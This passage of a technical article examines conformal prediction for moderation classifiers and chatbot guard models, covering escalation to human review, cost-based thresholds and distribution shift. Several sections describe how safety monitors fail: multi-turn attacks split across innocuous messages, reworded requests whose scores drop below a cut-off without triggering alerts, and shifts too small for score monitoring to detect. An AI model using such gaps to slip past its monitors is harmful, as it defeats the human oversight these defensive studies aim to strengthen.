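Suppose a predictor with 90% coverage processes 10,000 texts and gives both labels to 4,000 of them. About 1,000 sets lack the correct label. None of these are among the 4,000, so 1,000 of the 6,000 automatic decisions are wrong, or 16.7%. In general, if *b* is the share of two-label sets and there are no empty sets,

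error rate on automatic decisions = α / (1 − *b*).

The table applies the formula to 10,000 texts with α = 0.10.

| Two-label sets | Automatic decisions | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 12.5% |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 16.7% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

In the example, 9,000 sets contain the correct label, but 4,000 of those contain both labels and so could not have missed it. Coverage is 100% for two-label sets and 83.3% for single-label sets, so "90% coverage" does not mean that 90% of automatic decisions are correct. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would expose this difference.

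Even a good classifier would make about 1,000 errors, because the procedure sets its cut-offs to allow nearly as many errors as the target permits. When there are no ties, average coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(*n* + 1), so with 1,000 calibration examples it lies between 90% and 90.1%. A company with an unlucky calibration set could have lower coverage. At 88%, with the same 4,000 two-label sets, 1,200 of the 6,000 automatic decisions would be wrong, or 20%.

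The last row of the table shows what a classifier with random scores would produce with a separate cut-off for each class. A tenth of texts would score too low to get the label "harmful", another tenth would score too high to get the label "safe", and the remaining 80% would get both labels. Half of the automatic decisions would be wrong. Lowering α to 0.01 would raise coverage to 99%, but 98% of texts would get both labels, and half of the decisions on the other 2% would still be wrong.

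With empty sets the calculation changes, because every empty set is an error. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the general formula, in which *e* is the share of empty sets and *s* the share of single-label sets:

error rate on automatic decisions = (α − *e*) / *s*.

Suppose α is 0.10 and 1,000 of 10,000 sets miss the true label. If 600 of those are empty and no set has two labels, the remaining 9,400 sets contain 400 errors, or 4.3%. The automatic decisions are then 95.7% accurate, which is higher than the 90% coverage.

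A company can estimate this error rate without labelling any new texts, because it only has to count the sets of each size. It can't do the same for harmful texts alone, because it would have to know which of the texts with two-label sets are harmful. Suppose 500 texts are harmful, 50 of them get {safe} and 300 get both labels. The system then decides 200 harmful texts automatically and wrongly labels a quarter of them safe.

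### Limiting a particular error

Coverage counts every error equally, but some errors may matter much more to an operator than others. Conformal risk control, the subject of *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), measures error with a loss that the user chooses, instead of by whether the set lacks the correct label. The loss must have a maximum, *B*, and must never rise as the sets grow. As Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, the method chooses the least cautious setting at which the average loss on the *n* calibration examples is at most α − (*B* − α)/*n*. The expected loss on a new item is then at most α. With a maximum loss of 1, α = 0.10 and 1,000 examples, the average loss must be at most 0.0991.

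A moderation team could, for example, set the loss at 1 for a missed death threat and 0.2 for a missed insult. It should calibrate on harmful examples only, because if 5% of all texts are harmful, the average loss over all texts can't exceed 0.05 even when the system misses every harmful one. If every miss has a loss of 1, the method gives the same cut-off as class-conditional calibration. With 199 harmful examples and α = 0.10, both allow 19 misses.

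The error rate on automatic decisions doesn't meet the requirement that the loss never rises. Suppose one of ten automatic decisions is wrong, and a more cautious setting sends five of the correct ones to a reviewer. The error rate goes up from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos and Bates describe another method for this case, which computes an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each level of classifier confidence, starting from the highest, and stops before the limit exceeds α. The decisions above the level where it stops are then at least 1 − α accurate, with a probability the user chooses. People often take coverage to mean this kind of accuracy. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to losses that can rise, and its applications also include classifiers that decide only some cases.

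A classifier that makes too many errors can reach this kind of accuracy only by withholding some decisions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) shows that a classifier with error rate μ must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its decisions to reach a lower target rate α. With 12% errors and a 5% target, it must withhold at least 7.4%, and that minimum is enough only if every withheld decision would have been wrong. Kotte tested the approach on language models that extracted names, answered questions or filled in forms. With targets of 20% or below, the best of three statistical bounds could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, mostly because the models made too many errors.

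For a chatbot, the worst error is often a missed attack. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) limits this error for guard models that answer only "block" or "allow". These models give no score, so there is no cut-off to adjust, and the paper's methods adjust the model's instructions instead. In the simpler of the two methods, a program writes several candidate sets of instructions and tests each on attacks that were not used to write them. It keeps the candidates whose upper confidence limit on the rate of missed attacks is below α, then picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. Testing many candidates makes a lucky result more likely, so the confidence limit has to be stricter. With ten candidates and a 5% overall chance of error, instructions that miss none of 100 attacks get an upper limit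 of about 5.2%. On four datasets of attacks, the selected instructions consistently kept the rate of missed attacks within the target.

A strict limit on missed detections leads to more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) reports that a monitor for language-model outputs had a high false-alarm rate when the permitted rate of missed detections was low. The same trade-off applies if the operator limits false alarms instead. Angelopoulos and Bates set a cut-off for toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages so that at most 10% of non-toxic comments would be flagged, and the system caught 70% of the toxic ones.

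### ConformalGuard

False positives are the main worry when a system acts without asking anyone. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) designed a system that limits false positives before it acts automatically. They tested it on filtering 39,935 public emails. Of the unwanted emails, 28.7% were phishing and the rest were spam.

A language model first scores each email for how suspicious it is. The system then computes the email's conformal p-value for "legitimate" from the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails. The p-value determines what happens next:

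- above 0.10, the email goes through;
- above 0.01 and up to 0.10, an analyst reviews it;
- above 0.005 and up to 0.01, a specialist reviews it;
- at 0.005 or below, the system blocks it, and a person can reverse the decision.

On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails don't go straight through, at most 1% reach a specialist or are blocked, and at most 0.5% are blocked. If 10,000 emails include 200 phishing attempts, the limits for the 9,800 legitimate ones are 980, 98 and 49 on average. The system never checks whether an email would be unusual among phishing emails, so it produces no two-label sets and guarantees no limit on how much phishing it lets through.

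Bista and colleagues compared the conformal cut-off with one tuned in the usual way on validation data. Both were meant to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails. They used BERT, a small language model trained for the task, and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, without task-specific training.

| Model | Usual cut-off: legitimate emails flagged | Usual cut-off: unwanted emails caught | Conformal cut-off: legitimate emails flagged | Conformal cut-off: unwanted emails caught |
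|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal cut-off kept all three models within the limit, but with GPT-4o it let through nearly half of the unwanted emails. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so there were few possible cut-offs. One was too strict, and the next flagged too many legitimate emails (1.5%). Averaging the scores from three runs, with some randomness in the model's answers, produced 105 different scores. The system then caught 73.2% of unwanted emails and flagged 0.5% of legitimate ones.

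In a simulation with BERT where 2% of emails were unwanted, the conformal cut-off reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, but about 22% of the flagged emails were still legitimate. BERT's high catch rate may partly come from learning differences between the collections the emails were drawn from, rather than signs of phishing, since a simple classifier could identify an email's collection 97.7% of the time. The limit on false positives doesn't depend on how BERT tells emails apart, but it requires new legitimate emails to resemble the 2,000 used for calibration.

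A conformal predictor with separate cut-offs for harmful and safe texts can set a different limit on each kind of error. A chatbot company could choose α = 0.01 for harmful requests and α = 0.05 for safe ones. On average, the chatbot would then automatically allow at most 1% of harmful requests and automatically refuse at most 5% of safe ones. These limits hold even for a classifier with random scores, but reviewers would then have to read the 94% of requests that got both labels.

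## Escalating when the set holds both labels

The simplest way to run a moderation system on conformal sets is to allow a text whose set is {safe}, block one whose set is {harmful}, and escalate one whose set is {safe, harmful} to a human reviewer or a stronger model. Robot designers already use a similar rule. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes KnowNo, a system that builds a conformal set of actions a robot might take and asks a person for help unless the set contains exactly one action.

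A good escalation rule sends reviewers many of the classifier's mistakes and few of its correct decisions, but coverage doesn't guarantee either. Without empty sets, the error rate on automatic decisions is α/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of texts with two-label sets, but *b* could be 5% or 80%. Measuring how well the rule works therefore requires tests on real texts.

### A test on comments from news sites

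Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, tested the rule on Civil Comments. They kept only comments with at least ten raters, which left 315,685 for training, 33,611 for calibration and 38,855 for testing. This selection raised the share of toxic comments from 7.9% in the full dataset to 38.5%.

The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the correct label was the raters' majority verdict. Three of the four versions also learned to predict how much the raters disagreed, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. With α = 0.10, a comment went to review if its set contained both labels. In the versions that predicted disagreement, a comment also went to review if its conformal interval for disagreement extended above a limit that a moderator would set.

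Without involving moderators, Villate-Castillo and colleagues counted how often the classifier's own prediction was wrong on the comments with two-label sets. The table gives the range across the four versions. The F1 score on all test comments was about 72.

| Cut-offs | Coverage | Two-label comments the classifier got wrong | F1 score on single-label comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled cut-off | 90% | 41–42% | 80–81 |
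| Separate cut-offs for toxic and non-toxic | 90% | 35–37% | 83 |

Both kinds of cut-off clearly picked out the harder comments. The difference between the two rows probably comes from the shape of the band. A pooled cut-off gives a band symmetrical around a harm score of 0.5, where a classifier is wrong most often. Separate cut-offs can stretch the band further to one side. Reviewers then see more comments that the classifier labelled correctly, and the comments left to the system are easier.

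The results also allow a rough estimate of the reviewers' workload. When a pooled cut-off produces two-label sets, every single-label set contains the label that the classifier prefers. Each of the classifier's mistakes therefore either gets a two-label set or uses up part of the error that α allows. If ε is the classifier's error rate and *m* is the share of two-label texts that it gets wrong,

ε = α + *m* × *b*, so *b* = (ε − α) / *m*.

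An F1 score of 72 implies an error rate of about 22% if misses and false alarms are equally common. With *m* = 0.41, the share of comments that go to review is (0.22 − 0.10) / 0.41, or about 29%. Out of 10,000 comments, moderators would read 2,900 and find about 1,200 of the classifier's 2,200 mistakes. The other 1,000 mistakes would be among the 7,100 automatic decisions, an error rate of 14%. If moderators read 2,900 comments chosen at random, they would find about 640 mistakes.

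These figures depend on the unusual mix of comments, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the system on a more realistic mix. In the full dataset, a classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would be wrong only 8% of the time. Any useful classifier would therefore have an error rate below 10%, so the rule would escalate nothing with a pooled cut-off and α = 0.10. A company with ordinary comment traffic would need separate cut-offs or a much smaller α.

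Training the classifier to predict disagreement made little difference to which mistakes reached review. With a pooled cut-off, it raised the share of wrong verdicts among two-label comments from 40.8% to at most 42.0%. When predicted disagreement was used as a separate trigger for review, the versions tuned to catch 85% of the comments that raters actually disagreed about also flagged 56% to 65% of the others.

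### Why half is the ceiling

Under this rule, 59% of reviews turn out to be unnecessary, and no rule could make that share much lower. Suppose the classifier is calibrated, so that 30% of the texts with a harm score of 0.30 are harmful. It calls all of these texts safe and is wrong about 30% of them. In general, its chance of error on a text with harm score *p* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is never above one half, so on average at least half of the reviews under any rule will be unnecessary.

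The average error rate over any band of scores can't exceed one half either. If a classifier were wrong about 60% of the texts in a band, reversing its verdicts there would make it right about 60% of them. An error rate above 50% would therefore show that the scores were badly calibrated, not that the escalation rule was unusually good.

A rate of 41% is high relative to this ceiling. In the household-chemicals example, the band ran from 0.30 to 0.62. If texts were spread evenly over that band and the scores were calibrated, the classifier would misclassify 41.5% of them. Some of the remaining reviews are useful too, because a correct verdict of "safe" at a score of 0.49 is close to a lucky guess, and nobody can tell beforehand which guesses will be correct.

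The measure is a poor target on its own, though. A band from 0.49 to 0.51 would score close to 50% but catch hardly any mistakes. A company also needs to know what share of all the classifier's mistakes reaches a reviewer, which is a little over half in the estimate above. Villate-Castillo and colleagues combine their measure with a second one, the share of contested comments that the system identifies, but this concerns the raters' disagreement rather than the classifier's mistakes.

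### Empty sets need review too

A system that escalates only two-label sets doesn't specify what to do with an empty set. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025), in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*, used empty sets as the signal to abstain. They used a modified set of toxic Wikipedia comments, each of which can belong to several categories of toxicity. Their method treats each category as a separate yes-or-no problem and adjusts the thresholds for categories with few calibration examples. Coverage stayed valid on average, and they report that the method gave practical estimates of uncertainty even for rare categories. They did not test whether two-label sets catch a classifier's mistakes, so their results provide little evidence for or against escalating those sets.

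Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count both empty sets and two-label sets as a refusal to decide. That is the safer rule, since an accurate classifier can produce empty sets instead of two-label sets. Under this rule, raising α doesn't always reduce the number of reviews. A reviewer would see question 5 in the chemicals series at α = 0.10 and α = 0.25, but not at α = 0.20, where its set is {harmful}.

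Some classifiers can't produce many single-label sets at any α. In one experiment by Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, on a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, at most about 40% of the sets had one label, and the rest of the items went undecided. They also found that two values of α can lead to the same number of refusals but different error rates, in which case the smaller value is the better choice. They recommend plotting the error rate against the refusal rate before choosing α, since very low error rates may require more refusals than an organisation can handle.

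### What the conformal step adds to two cut-offs

When the only labels are "safe" and "harmful", escalating every set that contains both is the same as reviewing every text whose harm score falls between two cut-offs. An engineer could set the cut-offs at 0.30 and 0.62 by hand, and the system would treat all seven chemicals questions the same way it does with conformal prediction.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, compared conformal sets with simpler cut-offs on exam questions with ten possible answers. Three language models discussed each question over four rounds and gave a probability for every answer, and the system averaged the probabilities. All three models agreed on a wrong answer for 586 of the 4,158 test questions and on the right answer for 3,434. Wang and colleagues checked how many of these unanimous answers each rule would send to a person. The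 entropy rule in the table is based on how evenly the probability is spread over the answers.

| Rule for escalating | Wrong unanimous answers escalated | Right unanimous answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set with more than one answer, α = 0.05 | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below a fixed 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

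The conformal rule escalated about 15 more wrong answers than the fixed cut-off did, and about 175 more right ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the simple rules perform comparably. The conformal rule's results also varied widely between subjects, because Wang and colleagues calibrated it separately for each one. In law it escalated 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a person would have had to check nearly everything. In mathematics the models' unanimous answers were wrong only 5% of the time, about as often as α allowed, and the rule escalated 4 of the 35 wrong answers.

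Wang and colleagues see the coverage guarantee and the list of still-plausible answers as the two remaining advantages of conformal sets. In engineering, for example, the final sets contained 3.8 answers on average, so a reviewer could concentrate on about four answers out of ten. The list is of no use for a harm classifier, because a set of "safe" and "harmful" includes every possible answer. Wang and colleagues also note that larger sets are less informative to a reviewer when there are only two options.

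The guarantee carries over, whereas a hand-picked band has no such limits on either kind of error. But an engineer who tuned each cut-off on the same labelled examples would get nearly the same values. With 199 examples, the 90th percentile of the nonconformity scores is the 180th smallest, which is also the conformal cut-off. The conformal correction matters mainly for small calibration sets.

Setting the cut-offs from labelled data is more important than the correction, because the scores can be very misleading. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven public collections, which include comments and requests to chatbots. All six were overconfident, so Hu corrected their scores with temperature scaling, which divides log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) by a constant fitted to labelled data. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.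 A harm score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with a constant of 2.7, and 0.62 with 9.0. A system that reviewed only texts with less than 90% confidence would therefore have automatically blocked some texts whose corrected scores were close to even odds.

Temperature scaling doesn't change conformal sets. It keeps the texts in the same order, and a conformal cut-off depends only on that order, so the cut-off moves with the scores. Neither method can therefore help if the ranking is bad. On Civil Comments, Yadav measured how often a toxic comment scored higher than a non-toxic one. The figure was 95% for Perspective API and between 57% and 72% for three guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", where 50% is chance. A company that calibrated such a guard model on these comments could meet the coverage target only by giving a large share of them both labels.

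Yadav therefore separates choosing a signal for escalation from choosing a cut-off. Conformal prediction only sets the cut-off. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) develops a signal by training a second model to predict when a language-model moderator will be wrong, using several features of its output, and to explain what kind of uncertainty is involved. A company could apply conformal cut-offs to this second model's predictions. It could also drop prediction sets entirely and use the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which either gives one answer or abstains, and limits the error rate among the answers it gives. That guarantee suits an operator who cares about automatic decisions better than coverage does.

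### Choosing the band by cost

The conformal band depends on how often the classifier confuses the two kinds of text. An older approach, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues trace to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, starts from the penalty for mistakes. If every mistake has a penalty of 1 and declining to decide has a penalty of λ, Chow's rule is to decline whenever the more likely label has a probability below 1 − λ. With λ = 0.3, a harm classifier would escalate every text with a score between 0.3 and 0.7.

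In moderation, missing a harmful text and blocking a safe one are rarely equally bad. Suppose a miss has a loss of 10, a wrongful block 1 and a review 0.5, and reviewers always find the correct label. For a text with harm score *p*, the expected loss is then 10*p* for allowing it, 1 − *p* for blocking it and 0.5 for sending it to review.

Review has a lower expected loss than allowing the text when *p* is above 0.05, and a lower expected loss than blocking it when *p* is below 0.50. The best band for review is therefore 0.05 to 0.50, whereas the conformal band in the chemicals example runs from 0.30 to 0.62.

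| No. | Harm score *p* | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest action | Conformal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | allow | allow |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | review | allow |
| 3 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | review | review |
| 4 | 0.49 | 4.90 | 0.51 | 0.50 | review | review |
| 5 | 0.51 | 5.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | block | review |
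| 6 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | block | block |
| 7 | 0.98 | 9.80 | 0.02 | 0.50 | block | block |

The two rules give different decisions for questions 2 and 5. Question 2 asks which cleaning products one should never mix. The classifier rates it as probably safe, but a 10% chance of a miss that costs 10 is enough to justify a review. The difference on question 5 hardly matters, since blocking it costs only 0.01 less than reviewing it. Over all seven questions, the expected cost is 2.41 for the cost rule and 2.92 for the conformal rule. If a review cost more than about 0.91, no text would be worth reviewing, and blocking everything with a score above 0.09 would give the lowest expected cost.

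Human reviewers also make mistakes, and reading harmful material may be worse for them than reading ordinary texts. The theory of three-way decisions, in which the options are to accept, defer or reject, allows the cost of deferring to depend on the case. Derner gives the general formulas, which come from Yao. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *W* the cost of a wrongful block, and *R*<sub>h</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub> the costs of sending a harmful and a safe text to review. If correct automatic decisions cost nothing and the lower limit comes out below the upper one, review is cheapest when *p* lies between

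*R*<sub>s</sub> / (*R*<sub>s</sub> + *M* − *R*<sub>h</sub>) and (*W* − *R*<sub>s</sub>) / (*W* − *R*<sub>s</sub> + *R*<sub>h</sub>).

Suppose reviewers misjudge 5% of harmful texts and 5% of safe ones. Reviewing a harmful text then has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0, and reviewing a safe one has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.55. The best band shrinks from 0.05–0.50 to about 0.06–0.31. Question 4 falls outside it, so the system should block the question without review. A fairly small rate of human error can thus greatly narrow the range in which review is worthwhile, but the conformal band does not depend on that rate.

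Derner applied three-way decisions to robots that must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner set a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute when the chance that the instruction is unsafe is below 1/19, or about 5%, refuse when it is above 60%, and ask in between. The full system also recognises ambiguous and impossible instructions. With three small language models and household instructions, its average penalty per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler set-ups such as asking the model directly. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In other settings, such as a factory cell, its average penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons,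 though never significantly higher.

The cost rule needs fine-grained probabilities, which language models don't always supply. You can estimate a probability by asking the model the same question ten times and counting the answers, but the ten answers are often unanimous. If unanimous votes for "clear" are right 93% of the time and the robot requires a probability of almost 95% to act, it will never act on the vote alone. Derner observed this failure in two of six model configurations and avoided it by combining the vote with graded ratings of risk and ambiguity.

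### The case for each rule

The conformal rule doesn't require anyone to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Nobody knows whether missing a request for help with poisoning is 10 or 1,000 times as bad as refusing a worried parent. In a rule that uses this ratio, setting it to 100 lowers the lower limit for review from 0.05 to 0.005. Scores that low are also hard to trust. For a model that needs a temperature constant of 2.7, a raw score of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 0.15, so a rule with a lower limit of 0.05 would let the text through on its raw score when it should go to review.

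A low average loss can also hide serious failures. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), a paper on medical diagnosis, points out that the errors may be concentrated in a rare and severe class. A separate coverage guarantee for harmful texts gives some protection, although severe harms that make up a small part of the harmful class could still go undetected. The paper also criticises coverage, because the doctor or system can choose a harmful action even when the set contains the true diagnosis. Its method adds a penalty for a specified list of severe errors.

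The main argument for the cost rule is that a coverage target does not account for how much damage errors do. If a new kind of misuse makes misses ten times as damaging, the conformal band stays where it is until someone changes α. If the classifier improves and its error rate drops below α, the two-label sets disappear, even if reviewers have time to spare and would still catch serious mistakes. Derner similarly objects that a conformal guarantee applies to sets of labels, not to the consequences of acting on them.

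Which classifier is better also depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. In Hu's tests, OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B raised false alarms on 19% and missed 9%. If 5% of texts are harmful and both errors have a weight of 1, OLMo has the lower expected loss, at 0.12 per text compared with 0.18 for Qwen. If the weight of a miss rises to 10, Qwen has the lower expected loss, at 0.22 compared with 0.36.

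An operator can combine the two rules by using costs to choose a separate α for each class. In the chemicals example, setting α to 0.15 for safe texts removes "safe" from question 5's set and lowers the upper limit of the band to about 0.50, as the cost rule requires. The operator also learns that, with this limit, the system may automatically block up to 15% of safe texts. The guarantee assumes that nobody chose α by looking at the calibration scores, so the operator should use one batch of labelled texts to choose it and another to calibrate. Where scores are reasonably well calibrated and people can roughly agree on costs, choosing α this way seems better than using a default of 0.10, which reflects neither the stakes nor the cost of a review.

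### Requests to AI models

Nobody appears to have published a test of how many of a guard model's mistakes on requests to a chatbot end up in two-label sets. The closest test of prediction sets is in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), which sorts requests into 14 categories, one of them safe, so the evidence for {safe, harmful} sets on such requests is indirect.

In an experiment on human review, Hu ranked the texts by the model's confidence, assumed that a person would check the least confident half, and measured the errors in the other half. A conformal predictor with a pooled cut-off also escalates the least confident texts, so each result corresponds to some value of α. The last two columns of the table follow from ε = α + *m* × *b*.

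| Model | Error rate without review | Error rate on the automatic half | Corresponding α | Reviewed items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | about 2% | about 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | about 4% | about 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.1% | 24.7% | about 12% | about 40% |

Sending items with both labels to review cut the error rate on the remaining automatic decisions by about two-thirds for Qwen but by less than a quarter for OLMo, which was often confident and wrong. OLMo still scores best on the measure that Villate-Castillo and colleagues used, the share of reviewed items that the model got wrong, because it makes so many mistakes. These are small, older models, and half of Hu's items were harmful, so the exact figures would not apply to a current guard model on ordinary traffic.

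*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies conformal methods directly to chatbot conversations, but without two-label sets. It targets attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages, each of which may look innocent. The system scores the conversation after every turn, with a low score meaning probable harm, and halts it as soon as the score falls to a cut-off. The main version checks each reply before the user sees it, and another version checks the user's message before the model replies.

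Zhang and colleagues calibrate the system only on harmful conversations, each labelled with the turn where the model first gives an unsafe reply. They choose the least cautious cut-off that halts enough of these conversations in time. If the target is 90%, a new harmful conversation has at least a 90% chance of being halted before the user sees anything unsafe, provided it is exchangeable with the calibration conversations. The turns within a conversation can depend on each other, since only whole conversations have to be exchangeable. Fifteen calibration conversations are enough for a 90% target, but guaranteeing 95% with 15 would require halting every conversation at the start.

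Because calibration uses no benign conversations, the guarantee doesn't limit false refusals. Zhang and colleagues reduced them by combining a guard model's score with a measure of how far each reply is from a collection of benign replies. They tested the system on six datasets, measuring the share of attacks that succeeded when it wrongly halted 5% of benign conversations. That share was between 3% and 13% on the four datasets where a language model played the attacker, and 20% and 47% on the two based on attacks written by people. In the dataset with the 47% rate, the chatbot had instructions to comply as much as possible. Allowing the system to halt 12.4% of benign conversations there lowered the rate to 24%.

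Conf-Guard has a cut-off for "harmful" but not for "safe", so it halts every conversation that a two-label predictor might have escalated. A second cut-off, calibrated on benign conversations, would separate the clear attacks from the doubtful cases. But the user in a live chat is waiting for an answer, so the doubtful conversations would probably have to go to a stronger model instead of a person.

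## What distribution shift does to the sets

A conformal predictor's guarantee requires new texts to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but real traffic seldom stays the same for long. News events bring new topics, a service opens in another country, and people reword requests that a chatbot has refused. Statisticians call this difference between the calibration examples and later texts a distribution shift. The predictor keeps using the old cut-offs, and the sets it produces don't show that the guarantee no longer holds.

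### Fixed cut-offs

After a shift, coverage of harmful texts is the share of them that still score at least *t*<sub>h</sub>. The cut-offs in the household-chemicals example are *t*<sub>h</sub> = 0.30 and *t*<sub>s</sub> = 0.62. If a new wording lowers the score of a kind of harmful request from 0.9 to 0.5, the request gets both labels and a reviewer sees it. If the score falls to 0.1 instead, the request gets {safe} and the chatbot answers it without alerting anyone, so people are less likely to notice a larger drop.

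Before the shift, 10% of harmful texts scored below 0.30, so coverage was 90%. If the share below 0.30 rises to 35%, coverage falls to 65%. The number of escalated texts can rise, fall or stay level, so it is not a reliable sign of the change. The table shows 10,000 texts, 500 of them harmful. In every row, 1,900 safe texts also score between the cut-offs and go to review.

| | Harmful texts given {safe} | Harmful texts given both labels | Harmful texts given {harmful} | All texts escalated |
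|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 50 | 150 | 300 | 2,050 |
| After, if many scores fall into the band | 175 | 250 | 75 | 2,150 |
| After, if as many enter the band as leave it | 175 | 150 | 175 | 2,050 |
| After, if most scores in the band fall below it | 175 | 50 | 275 | 1,950 |

The number of harmful texts that the system wrongly allows more than triples in all three cases, while the escalation rate changes by at most one percentage point. An ordinary change in what people are discussing could easily change the escalation rate by more than that.

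Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, describe the loss of coverage as the share of items whose correct label drops out of the set minus the share whose correct label enters it. They measured both shares with four older open models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated on answers each model gave alone, then showed it an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. The correct answer dropped out of the set in 19.8% of cases and entered it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 points, from 90% to about 74%.

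Here the rise in the escalation rate would have been a warning. When the four models' probabilities were averaged, the system acted alone on 45% of questions before the pressure and only 9% under it. But how much the rate rises depends on how widely the pressure is applied. When Hu and Su applied it only to the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%. The escalation rate would have changed little, because many of these questions would have gone to review anyway.

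Some errors also went unreviewed. When the pressure turned a right answer into a wrong one, the averaged system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time, compared with 71% for the largest single model, Qwen2.5-32B. Lowering α to 0.05 reduced the averaged system's rate to 1.9%, but it then acted without review on fewer than 3% of the questions.

### Monitoring the scores

A company could watch the harm scores instead of the escalation rate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has fallen from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels the new texts, which may take days or weeks. The scores are available immediately. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 scores with 100 from normal operation. For every value between 0 and 1, it calculates the share of scores below that value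 in each group, and it raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a limit.

Across four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, the monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, after about 40 texts on average. But the shifts were large, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so the monitor was detecting a change in the mix of texts rather than a loss of accuracy. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor on such traffic.

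The shift in the table would be much harder to detect. If only 5% of texts are harmful and only their scores change, the largest difference can't grow by more than 0.05. Two samples of 100 scores from identical traffic differ by about 0.12 on average by chance. A company could use longer windows, but it would then detect the shift later.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

If the kind of shift is known, the old calibration examples may still be enough. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) covers the case where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. The method weights each calibration example by how common such inputs are now, divided by how common they were at calibration, and uses a weighted percentile as the cut-off.

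Suppose a chatbot's traffic was 90% English and 10% French at calibration, and the French share then rises to 30%. In both languages, 5% of requests are harmful. The classifier is worse at French, so 37% of harmful French requests score below 0.30, compared with 7% of harmful English ones. At calibration, the share of harmful requests below 0.30 was 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 37% = 10%. It is now 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 37% = 16%, so coverage of harmful requests has dropped from 90% to 84%. Reweighting counts each English example as 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 of an example and each French one as 0.3/0.1 = 3. The company then lowers *t*<sub>h</sub> until only 10% of the weighted harmful examples are below it.

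The new text also has a weight, and if that weight is large enough, both labels go into the set. With 199 calibration examples in each class, an average weight of 1 and α = 0.10, this happens when the new text's weight is above about 22. So in principle, when a kind of text becomes far more common, texts of that kind go to review regardless of their scores.

Large weights can weaken the coverage guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common and everything else stays nearly the same. Any bound that scales with the largest weight then effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21, so 199 examples would count as about nine. In the French example, the new cut-off would depend heavily on the 20 or so harmful French requests in the calibration set.

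The method also can't correct for inputs that calibration never included. The theory assumes that every kind of input that occurs now could also have occurred at calibration (*KMM-CP*, 2026). A request in a newly invented code violates this assumption, so there is no calibration example like it to give more weight. Even when the assumption holds, someone has to estimate the weights, usually by training a model to tell old texts from new ones.

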